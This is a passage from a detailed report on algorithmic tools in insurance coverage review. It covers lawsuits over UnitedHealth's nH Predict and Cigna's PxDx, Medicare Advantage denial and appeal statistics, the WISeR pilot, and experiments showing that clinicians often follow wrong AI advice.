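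The date of a review affects who faces a denial. Suppose the tool predicts that the woman will go home on day sixteen, and the coordinator schedules a review for day fourteen. If the tool had predicted day thirty, the coordinator might have scheduled the review two weeks later. A director can deny only the cases that someone refers, so a shorter prediction can put a patient's case before a director sooner, even if the director never sees the prediction.

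According to the brief, medical directors "never relied on" the tool to deny a prior authorization request. The brief cites a paragraph of a declaration by Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, but Druga does not say this in that paragraph. She says that from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request for nursing-facility care to a medical director. Elsewhere she states that naviHealth does not use the reports to deny care. She does not say whether directors read them, or whether they saw the predicted length of stay before the patient's records.

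For about four years, staff generated a prediction just before a physician considered a denial, presumably to include with the referral. If directors saw the prediction, it could have anchored their judgment. A director could sincerely say that she relied on Medicare's criteria and still have applied them more strictly because the report predicted a short stay.

### The 1% target

The plaintiffs' case depends more on the pressure on employees to follow nH Predict than on the tool's prediction itself. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) argues that the tool's "recommendations" dictate coverage in practice, because UnitedHealth disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from them. The health news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that managers set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool projected.

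One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours. Since facilities generally count stays in whole days, the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. If one patient stays three days longer than projected, others have to leave early to keep the average on target, whatever their condition.

UnitedHealth's rule that coordinators cannot deny care does not refute this allegation. When a patient reaches her projected discharge date and still cannot climb stairs, the coordinator can approve more days, which pushes the average above the target, or refer the case to a director. A target on coordinators could therefore increase the number of cases that directors consider for denial, even if nobody pressures the directors. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce documents to show that it does not base directors' pay on how many requests they approve or deny. It argued that performance measures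 for coordinators were irrelevant because coordinators do not deny requests.

The lawyers also list how long each plaintiff's care lasted before UnitedHealth allegedly cut it off. All ten stays on the list ended within about 19 days. Four of them were Frank Perry's, and he lost coverage after roughly 19, 10, 12 and 14 days. The list is suggestive but weak evidence, because lawyers choose their plaintiffs and the list includes no patients whose coverage continued. UnitedHealth also says its records contradict Perry's separate allegation that it refused him inpatient rehabilitation.

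### What the Minnesota court has decided

On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the case because federal Medicare law overrides the state-law claims. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty to carry out a contract in good faith survived. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company followed those documents. The court will not decide whether any patient needed more days of care.

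In both cases, patients could proceed with a claim because the insurer had allegedly promised in writing that people would decide. An insurer could remove this protection by rewording its documents.

In an *Order* (2026) dated March 9, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota decided what evidence UnitedHealth had to hand over. She granted at least part of what the plaintiffs wanted in six of seven categories, by Becker's count.

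| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Design of nH Predict | How it works, its goals, who developed it, and whether the aim was to supplant physicians' decisions | The underlying data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
| Nursing-facility reviews | Policies and training materials since January 2017 | Policies for facilities where it does not use the tool |
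| Employees | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Money | Projected savings on care after hospital stays | The overall value and profits of its businesses |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Individual decisions | Names of the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients | Names for the rest of the proposed class |

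Under the order, the plaintiffs can learn whether UnitedHealth disciplined a coordinator for departing from a projection, which would help them prove that coordinators were pressured to follow the tool. Without the data and rules behind nH Predict, they will find it much harder to check whether the projection was accurate. Elkins deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

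A hearing on September 1, 2026, did not address that question either. UnitedHealth wanted to add a filed-rate defense more than a year after the deadline for such changes, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The filed-rate doctrine generally stops courts from awarding damages that would alter a price filed with a regulator, so the defense concerns money rather than how anyone reviewed a case. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that Elkins allowed the change. She also gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts, a month later than the court's May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set. After the hearing, the parties were still preparing for class certification.

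### Humana and UMR

*Barrows v. Humana*, listed in Georgetown Law's tracker of health care lawsuits, makes similar allegations about nH Predict against another large Medicare Advantage insurer. Druga confirms that naviHealth works for other insurers. *Cigna can't escape US allegations of illegal AI use* (Swift, 2025) described the Humana case as ongoing at the end of March 2025. The case shows that the complaint about nH Predict extends beyond one insurer, but it adds little to the public record on how physicians review cases.

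The Labor Department's settled case over bulk denials was against UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs health plans for employers. The US Department of Labor (2023) called UMR the largest company of its kind in the country. The department accused it of routinely denying claims for emergency room care and urine drug tests, starting in January 2015, in at least 2,136 self-insured plans, which state insurance law usually does not cover.

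The department alleged that UMR should have judged whether the drug tests were medically necessary but "applied no standard and simply denied all the claims", according to the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*. BenefitsPRO (2023) reports that UMR later allegedly narrowed the policy to deny only tests from outside an emergency room or urgent care center. A company spokesperson said the case concerned "administrative processes that are no longer in place".

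The US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) lists UMR's alleged breaches, including breaches of its duties to the plans' members and of the legal rules for denying a claim. UMR agreed to pay at least $20.25 million. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Settles With Labor Department for $20 Million* (2025) gives the terms as $68.85 for each covered drug-test claim, up to $103.27 more with documentation, a new review of the emergency room claims, and a penalty of 10% of the total payments.

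A settlement doesn't prove the allegations. If they were true, though, UMR's review of drug tests involved less scrutiny than anything alleged against Cigna, and it needed no sophisticated software because a blanket rule had decided every claim in advance. The small sums also help explain how such a practice could last, since few patients would hire a lawyer over $68.85. Cigna's PxDx also deals with what the company calls "high-volume, low-cost" services.

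### No time to look, and pressure to agree

The Cigna and UnitedHealth cases describe two ways human review can become a formality. At Cigna, the alleged problem is a lack of time. The PxDx software flags more claims than the doctors could read, so they sign in batches. Their signatures meet the formal requirement, but wrongly flagged claims go unnoticed because nobody has looked at the patient's record. This can happen even if the doctors are diligent and unbiased. Spending one minute on each of 60,000 claims would take a doctor 1,000 hours, and even a 31-day month has only 744.

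The alleged problem at UnitedHealth is that disagreeing with a projection can count against coordinators. They may have plenty of time, know the patient and believe that she needs another week. But if approving the week hurts their record, they have a reason to refer the case or to judge the patient more capable than she is. Over time they may stop noticing the conflict, because a projection is easier to believe when they can't safely reject it.

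Better wording on the screen would fix neither problem. Most adults read about four words a second, so the sentence "Check the patient's record before you deny" would take longer to read than Cigna's doctors allegedly spent on a whole claim. Software could block batch signatures, but Cigna would then need the extra doctors shown in the table above or have to flag fewer claims.

Careful wording also does little to relieve pressure. An honest summary might tell the coordinator that the patient fell on day ten and that the projection ignores the fall, but even if she agrees, her target will still be 1%. To remove that pressure, the insurer would have to change the target or stop using it to judge her. Legislators could require that, but Nebraska's ban on rewarding or penalizing reviewers for the number of denials they issue might not be enough. A length-of-stay target counts days rather than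 denials, and it can apply to a coordinator who has no power to deny claims.

How advice is presented starts to matter once a reviewer has several minutes and can disagree without being penalized. UnitedHealth says this is roughly true of its medical directors, who it says review cases individually and are not paid based on denials. If that is true, whether they saw a predicted length of stay before the patient's records is a serious design question.

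### What the records cannot show

None of these records shows what share of wrong recommendations reviewers accepted, because none establishes which recommendations were wrong. A denial signed in 1.2 seconds may still be correct. ProPublica reported, as Cigna pointed out, that PxDx let the company "cheaply identify claims that it had a right to deny". Drozd dismissed the claims for benefits without deciding whether any service was covered, and the UnitedHealth case has narrowed to the question of who made the decisions. The widely quoted allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is based on denials that patients successfully appealed, which are a small and unusual group.

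UnitedHealth says it offered the plaintiffs records for a random sample of patients and got no reply. Independent clinicians could review such a sample and estimate how many denials were wrong, but they could not tell what the directors would have decided without the tool.

That second question is hard to answer because, without the machine, a claim might not have received careful human review. The plaintiffs allege that PxDx let Cigna deny claims that it had previously paid. If so, many of these claims might otherwise have been paid with no doctor involved. At UnitedHealth, nH Predict and naviHealth, the company that runs it, arrived together in July 2019, so a later rise in denials could come from the tool, from naviHealth's staff and policies, or from both.

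A better comparison would be between denial rates before and after May 2023, when naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for prior authorization. The same organization apparently continued to review the same kind of request. If directors then denied a noticeably smaller share of the cases referred to them, the reports had probably influenced them. The comparison would be imperfect because federal regulators issued their new rule on Medicare Advantage coverage decisions that spring, and insurers may have started to adjust. The public filings do not include the figures needed for the comparison.

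## What denial and appeal figures can and cannot show

Court records don't show how many denials were wrong. Federal statistics, which cover millions of patients, show that Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most of the denials that patients and doctors appeal. But so few people appeal that the reversal rate is weak evidence of how many of the other denials were wrong.

### Four in five appeals succeed

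According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers denied all or part of 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those appealed, or about 380,000, at least in part. The reversal rate has been above 80% every year since 2019.

Denial rates can mislead because insurers receive different numbers of requests per member. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024, the highest share among the large insurers, while Elevance denied 4.2%, the lowest. But Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth only 1.0. Multiplying the two figures gives about 13 denials per 100 members at both companies. Centene, with 2.9 requests per member and a denial rate of 12.3%, had about 36.

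### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In 2023, people appealed 11.7% of denials and insurers reversed 81.7% of those, according to *MA insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization determinations in 2023* (2025), a summary from the American Hospital Association. For every 100 denials, that means insurers reversed about 10 on appeal and upheld about 2, while the other 88 were not appealed. If people had appealed every denial, the share reversed could have been anywhere from about 10%, if insurers had upheld all 88, to about 98%, if they had reversed them all.

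More generally, let *s* be the share of denials that people appeal, *r* the share of appealed denials that the insurer reverses, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that it would have reversed on appeal. If people appealed every denial, the share reversed would be *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *u*. The published statistics give *s* and *r* but put no limit on *u*, and that share depends mostly on *u* because *s* is so small.

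| Denials | Appealed (*s*) | Reversed on appeal (*r*) | Lowest possible share reversed if all appealed | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded example | 12% | 82% | 10% | 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |
| UnitedHealth complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |

A guess about *u* depends on who appeals. If doctors choose the cases they expect to win, the remaining denials are sounder than the appealed ones. But an appeal also takes time and persistence, which a patient recovering from surgery may lack even if her case is strong. Differences between insurers don't show whether the appealed cases are the stronger ones. If people mainly appealed their strongest cases, insurers with few appeals should have high reversal rates. Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6% of denials)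 and the lowest reversal rate (51.0% of appealed denials), but it is unusual in that it generally runs its own hospitals.

Even if everyone appealed, the reversal rate would not equal the error rate. The insurer decides the first appeal itself, so it can uphold a bad denial. It can also reverse a reasonable denial after the doctor sends a document the first reviewer didn't have. KFF mentions this as a possible explanation for some reversals. Suppose the nursing facility asks for ten more days for the woman with the broken hip but forgets to attach her latest therapy notes. The reviewer may be right to deny the days based on that file, and the appeal may then succeed because the notes have been added.

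### The 90% figure in the UnitedHealth complaint

The complaint against UnitedHealth bases nH Predict's alleged 90% error rate on successful appeals, but it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. Those results don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The 0.2% is far below KFF's 11.5% for Medicare Advantage as a whole, so the two figures probably measure different things.

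A reversed denial does not show that the tool predicted badly. The tool's error is the difference between the length of stay it estimates and the length of stay the patient needs. Even if the estimate was accurate, a patient could win her appeal because a medical director misapplied Medicare's criteria.

The 0.2% figure may be more troubling. If it is right, appeals corrected 18 of every 10,000 denials, so they gave patients almost no protection unless wrong denials were extremely rare.

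### What a random sample of denials showed

A better way to find wrong denials is to have independent experts review a random sample of files. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the federal health department's watchdog, did this for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records for some.

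They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* reports a projected total of 1,631 wrong denials that week, or nearly 85,000 a year if every week was similar.

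According to the inspector general's report, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorization requests in 2018 and overturned 86,193 of those denials, or just under 6%, on appeal. The 13% error rate in the random sample therefore suggests that roughly twice as many denials were wrong as were corrected on appeal. But 13% is far below the reversal rate of about 75% that the inspector general had found among appeals from 2014 to 2016, so treating that rate as the error rate for all denials would have overstated the problem several times over.

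The reviewers identified two common causes of wrong denials. Some insurers applied clinical criteria that Medicare does not have, such as requiring an X-ray before more advanced imaging. A federal rule has since restricted this practice, so the 13% may be out of date. In other cases, the insurer said the request lacked documentation when the medical records already in the file were sufficient. An assistant could prevent that mistake by directing the insurer's reviewer to the right page, but a summary that left the page out would make the mistake more likely.

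### The Senate investigation of post-acute care

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) examined how UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS covered post-acute care, which includes nursing-facility stays like the injured woman's. These companies cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members, and the investigation drew on more than 280,000 pages of their documents, according to RISE Health's *Medicare Advantage prior authorization investigation*. The subcommittee's majority staff, working for Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, concluded that the insurers were intentionally denying post-acute care to increase profits.

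Axios (2024) reports that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose every year while the company was automating its process. This rise, the finding most relevant to AI, would not be visible in national totals because they don't separate post-acute care from other services. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but naviHealth's staff and policies arrived along with its software, and insurers could pause prior authorization during the pandemic, which distorts comparisons between years. The trend also doesn't show whether the additional denials were wrong.

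According to AJMC, the staff recommended that CMS analyze denials by type of service, audit insurers whose denial rates jump, and limit how much predictive technology influences human decisions. The inspector general has since issued new reports on post-acute denials. Senator Richard Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, cited those reports in demanding more records from the same three companies, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, published by Blumenthal's office.

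### WISeR: who signs and how contractors earn money

WISeR, the federal pilot in traditional Medicare, is easier to examine because CMS publishes its rules. It began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. Private technology companies review requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can provide a service without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

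CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to conduct a medical review of a request and "confirm that it does not meet Medicare coverage criteria" before the contractor refuses it on coverage grounds. The word "confirm" suggests that the clinician starts from a conclusion someone else or the software has already reached. After a refusal, the requesting doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise.

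Contractors earn these payments only when they refuse. CMS takes the average Medicare spending associated with the service in the area and reduces it to reflect the share of claims that Medicare denied before the pilot. It pays the contractor 25% of the remainder, multiplied by 90%, 95% or 100% depending on the contractor's quality score. If the average is $1,000 and the reduction is 10%, a contractor earns $225 per refusal with the best quality score and $202.50 with the worst. Medicare instead pays its regular contractors based on what their reviews cost, as the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, explains in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

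CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A contractor can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits the request. The contractor loses the payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a contractor for poor performance.

The risk of losing the payment deters contractors from wrongly refusing requests, but only if someone contests the refusal. Resubmitting a request is easier than appealing, so doctors may resubmit more often than the 6.4% appeal rate in traditional Medicare suggests. If they give up, the contractor keeps its fee for a wrong refusal unless CMS intervenes. The fee goes to the company, not the clinician, but the company decides how many files she must review.

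### Early results from WISeR

The first study of the pilot's effects, by Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and colleagues, found that use of the targeted services fell immediately. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* explains that they used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and for six months after it. Steroid injections fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the new requirement caused the drop.

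The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the effect on other services fell from 21% to 18%. Barnett suggested that doctors may be adapting rapidly, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Neprash said the study could not show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also measured treatments rather than refusals. If a doctor stops ordering injections because the paperwork takes too long, there is no denial to appeal or audit.

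Figures on refusals come mainly from records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington State, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. An average across the six states would therefore combine very different processes.

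Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS wrote to Virtix in March 2026 about "denial patterns that raise questions" and sent letters about other problems to three more contractors. As Hanson notes, the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. The pilot may end before anyone finds out whether they did, because the temporary law that left it running expires on December 11, 2026, and a House committee has approved a ban on funding it.

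A figure from Texas might show how clinicians respond to the software. Healthcare Dive reports EFF's statement that 62% of requests there were approved initially and 84% after human review. Suppose this means that the software approved 62 of every 100 requests and sent the other 38 to clinicians, who approved 22. Clinicians would then have approved 58% of the requests they saw, which would be good evidence against wholesale rubber-stamping. But that 58% would be an override rate only if the software had recommended denying all 38.

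PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* instead describes the 62% as approvals on first submission. That figure may already include clinicians' decisions, since only a clinician can refuse a request on coverage grounds. If so, many of the later approvals could have followed resubmission with better documents, and the figures would be little evidence of whether clinicians question the software.

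### Were human reviewers any better?

The inspector general's findings support a common defense of AI in utilization review, that human reviewers made many wrong denials before insurers adopted it. The sample dates from June 2019, a month before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans. The inspector general also found that 18% of denied claims for care already received met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurer's billing rules. Most of these wrong denials came from human error, such as overlooking a document, or from faulty processing systems.

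But this does not show that AI-assisted review is any better. To find out, independent experts would need to check random samples of denials made with and without an assistant. Reversal rates cannot replace that check, because their rise from about 75% in 2014–16 to 80.7% in 2024 could reflect more mistakes, better-chosen appeals or more incomplete requests.

The defense also weakens the case for relying on a clinician's signature. If reviewers overlooked documents when working without AI, they may not notice when an assistant's summary leaves out the same documents.

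### The missing figure: time spent on denials

According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers must report how many requests they decide, whether they approve them, how many denials people appeal and how those appeals end. The federal statistics do not include the time clinicians spend on files that end in denial. CMS is testing more detailed reporting by plan and type of service in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. That would help separate nursing-facility stays from other care, but it still would not include the time spent reading files.

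Time limits for decisions measure how long a response takes, not how long a clinician spends on the request. WISeR contractors should usually answer within three days, but a request could wait in a queue for 71 hours, get one minute of a clinician's attention and still meet that target.

Review time can show that a clinician did not have time to use her judgment, but it cannot prove that she used it. If an insurer's reviewers typically denied care after 40 seconds with a 60-page file, they could not have read most of it. Insurers could measure and report these times themselves.

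## Experiments on clinicians who receive wrong machine advice

To measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice, experimenters give them cases with known answers, along with machine advice that is sometimes wrong. Denial and appeal figures can't show whether reviewers catch an assistant's mistakes, because nobody knows which recommendations were mistaken. Nearly all of the experiments concern diagnosis or prescribing, not coverage. In most of them, wrong advice made clinicians noticeably less accurate, even when they were experienced or knew that the machine could be wrong.

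### Physicians advised by language models

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects physicians from wrong machine advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

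The physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of each error because half of the second group's advice was correct. If the second group did as well as the first when the advice was correct, it chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with an error. Every physician had access to ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether faulty advice was worse than none.

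The physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A reviewer whose screen opens on a recommended denial sees the advice without choosing to.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same group repeated the design with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Physicians scored 7.6 points higher when the advice came with cues about its accuracy, so they evidently missed some errors without them.

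Errors planted by researchers may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own errors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that answers questions by searching medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones.

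When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician abandoned the right answer 35% of the time. How often they did so depended heavily on whether they thought any of the cited sources supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | Gave up a right first answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the advice | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |
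| None supports it | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |

Physicians who thought CORA's citations supported its advice agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong, but the difference was larger for wrong advice (57 points) than for right advice (43 points). These physicians were therefore less able to tell good advice from bad. The numbers for wrong advice are small, and physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its citations generously. Still, the pattern is worrying for coverage review, where a citation can be both accurate and misleading. A summary might correctly cite the page of therapy notes showing that the woman with the broken hip walked 150 feet down a corridor, but omit the next page, which shows that she failed to climb three stairs.

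Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, also left the model's errors in place. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, some with advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4 offered a single wrong diagnosis, between 25% and 31% of the radiologists' answers matched it. Between 63% and 80% matched the top entry when GPT-4 gave a wrongly ordered list of five. Some of these radiologists would have made the same mistake without help, so the figures are an upper limit on how often the advice misled them.

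In a separate study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. That is close to the 35% for CORA, but older experiments produced rates well above a third.

### What earlier experiments found

The problem is much older than language models. Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of automation bias in 2012, covering mainly clinical decision support. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they documented how often the bias occurs and what makes it better or worse. *Black Box Warning* describes harm outside the laboratory, in a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

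*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each shown with a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% correctly when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

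These numbers are often quoted, but the researchers did not compare the radiologists with anyone reading without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. The gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the study shows how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use.

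Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. On those figures, AI would lower overall accuracy if more than about one prediction in five came from the biased model.

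Some clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these images exposed the flaw, for example by highlighting low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clinicians who saw them recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

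Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether advice affects physicians differently when they think it comes from a machine. They showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI system and some to an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice reduced accuracy equally under either label. Radiologists rated the same advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, yet it swayed them just as much.

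This result supports Arizona's decision to cover advice from any source, not only AI. It also suggests that insurers will learn little by asking reviewers whether they trust the assistant, since the radiologists' stated opinions of the advice poorly predicted how they used it.

### Missing what the machine does not flag

Researchers distinguish commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from omission errors, in which a person overlooks something because the machine didn't flag it. In coverage review, a clinician would make a commission error by signing a wrongly recommended denial, and an omission error by overlooking a patient's fall that the summary left out.

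*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested how correct and incorrect alerts affected prescribing by 120 senior medical students. The students prescribed drugs for nine imaginary patients, and each list of drugs included one that was unsafe for the patient. Without any alerts, students missed the unsafe drug in 49% of cases. When an alert correctly identified it, they missed it in 8%. When the software gave no alert for the unsafe drug and a false alert for a safe one, they missed the unsafe drug in 78% of cases and left out the safe one in 64%.

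This happened even though the researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system. Every faulty case contained both a false alarm and a missed danger, so some students may have dealt with the false alarm and assumed they had found the problem. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a denial. If the assistant wrongly flags a form as missing, she may spend her time finding the form and never get to the therapy notes.

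Experienced clinicians make omission errors too. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 sets of mammograms alone, then assessed the same sets six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The mammograms included 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool.

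The readers handled false alarms much better. On 14 sets where the tool had marked healthy tissue, the share they correctly judged healthy rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose images six of the ten readers marked as suspicious when working alone. Only two did so with the tool, even though it had placed three marks on the images. The marks had low scores, between 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

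Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This change is small compared with the fall in detection, so most of the harm probably came from how readers interpreted what they saw. Lyell and colleagues note earlier research in which people looked at all the relevant information and still followed a wrong cue. A reviewer who opens the chart can therefore still be influenced by a summary she read first.

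The table compares the experiments that included a group or a round without advice. The results for Jabbour and colleagues are without explanations.

| Experiment | What the figure measures | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Correct diagnoses | 73% | 76% | 62% |
| Lyell and colleagues | Unsafe drugs caught | 51% | 92% | 22% |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancers caught that the AI missed | 71% | – | 39% |

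In all three experiments, clinicians would have done better with no advice than with wrong advice. This is evidence against a defense insurers might offer, that a reviewer is no worse off with a flawed assistant than alone.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Expertise helps, though not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% normal on their own but only 23% with the AI. Very experienced readers called 63% normal both times. But the mammography readers who missed so many cancers were also very experienced, so expertise may protect people better when the AI raises a false alarm than when it fails to flag a problem.

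The expertise also has to be in the right field. Gaube and colleagues found that 28% of radiologists misdiagnosed both of the X-rays that came with wrong advice, compared with 42% of physicians in internal or emergency medicine. An insurer's medical director may have practiced for thirty years and never managed a patient's recovery from a broken hip. The finding gives some support to laws such as Georgia's, which call for a clinical peer in the review, over laws that accept any physician.

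Individuals differed widely within both groups. Some physicians rejected both pieces of wrong advice, while some with good overall scores rejected neither. None of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues recorded predicted who would be susceptible, so an insurer could not easily avoid the problem by choosing which clinicians to hire.

The evidence on workload is mixed. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military found that people skip checks more often when they have a lot to attend to. But in Lyell and colleagues' experiment, students made about as many automation errors with 17 pieces of information as with six, and interruptions made no significant difference. However, 17 items is far fewer than a medical chart contains, and the students were already missing more than three-quarters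 of the unsafe drugs, so they had little room to get worse.

Time pressure matters most for insurers, but it is what we learn least about from these experiments. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. If they accepted wrong diagnoses at that pace, a reviewer with two minutes is unlikely to do better, but no one has shown how much worse she would do.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* explains that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. In experiments, the advice is wrong far more often than a useful product's advice would be. Half of the AI predictions in the Jabbour study were biased, and 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the Dratsch study were wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study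 of emergency decisions, limited wrong recommendations to three out of twelve because more might have made participants distrust the system. A reviewer whose assistant errs once in fifty files gets much less practice at disagreeing, so the experiments may understate her risk of missing its errors.

Gaube and colleagues found that physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones. Many apparently had doubts but followed the advice anyway. An insurer could make use of such doubts by giving reviewers an easy way to act on them, such as passing the file to a specialist without hurting their productivity figures.

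### Clinicians who ignored good advice

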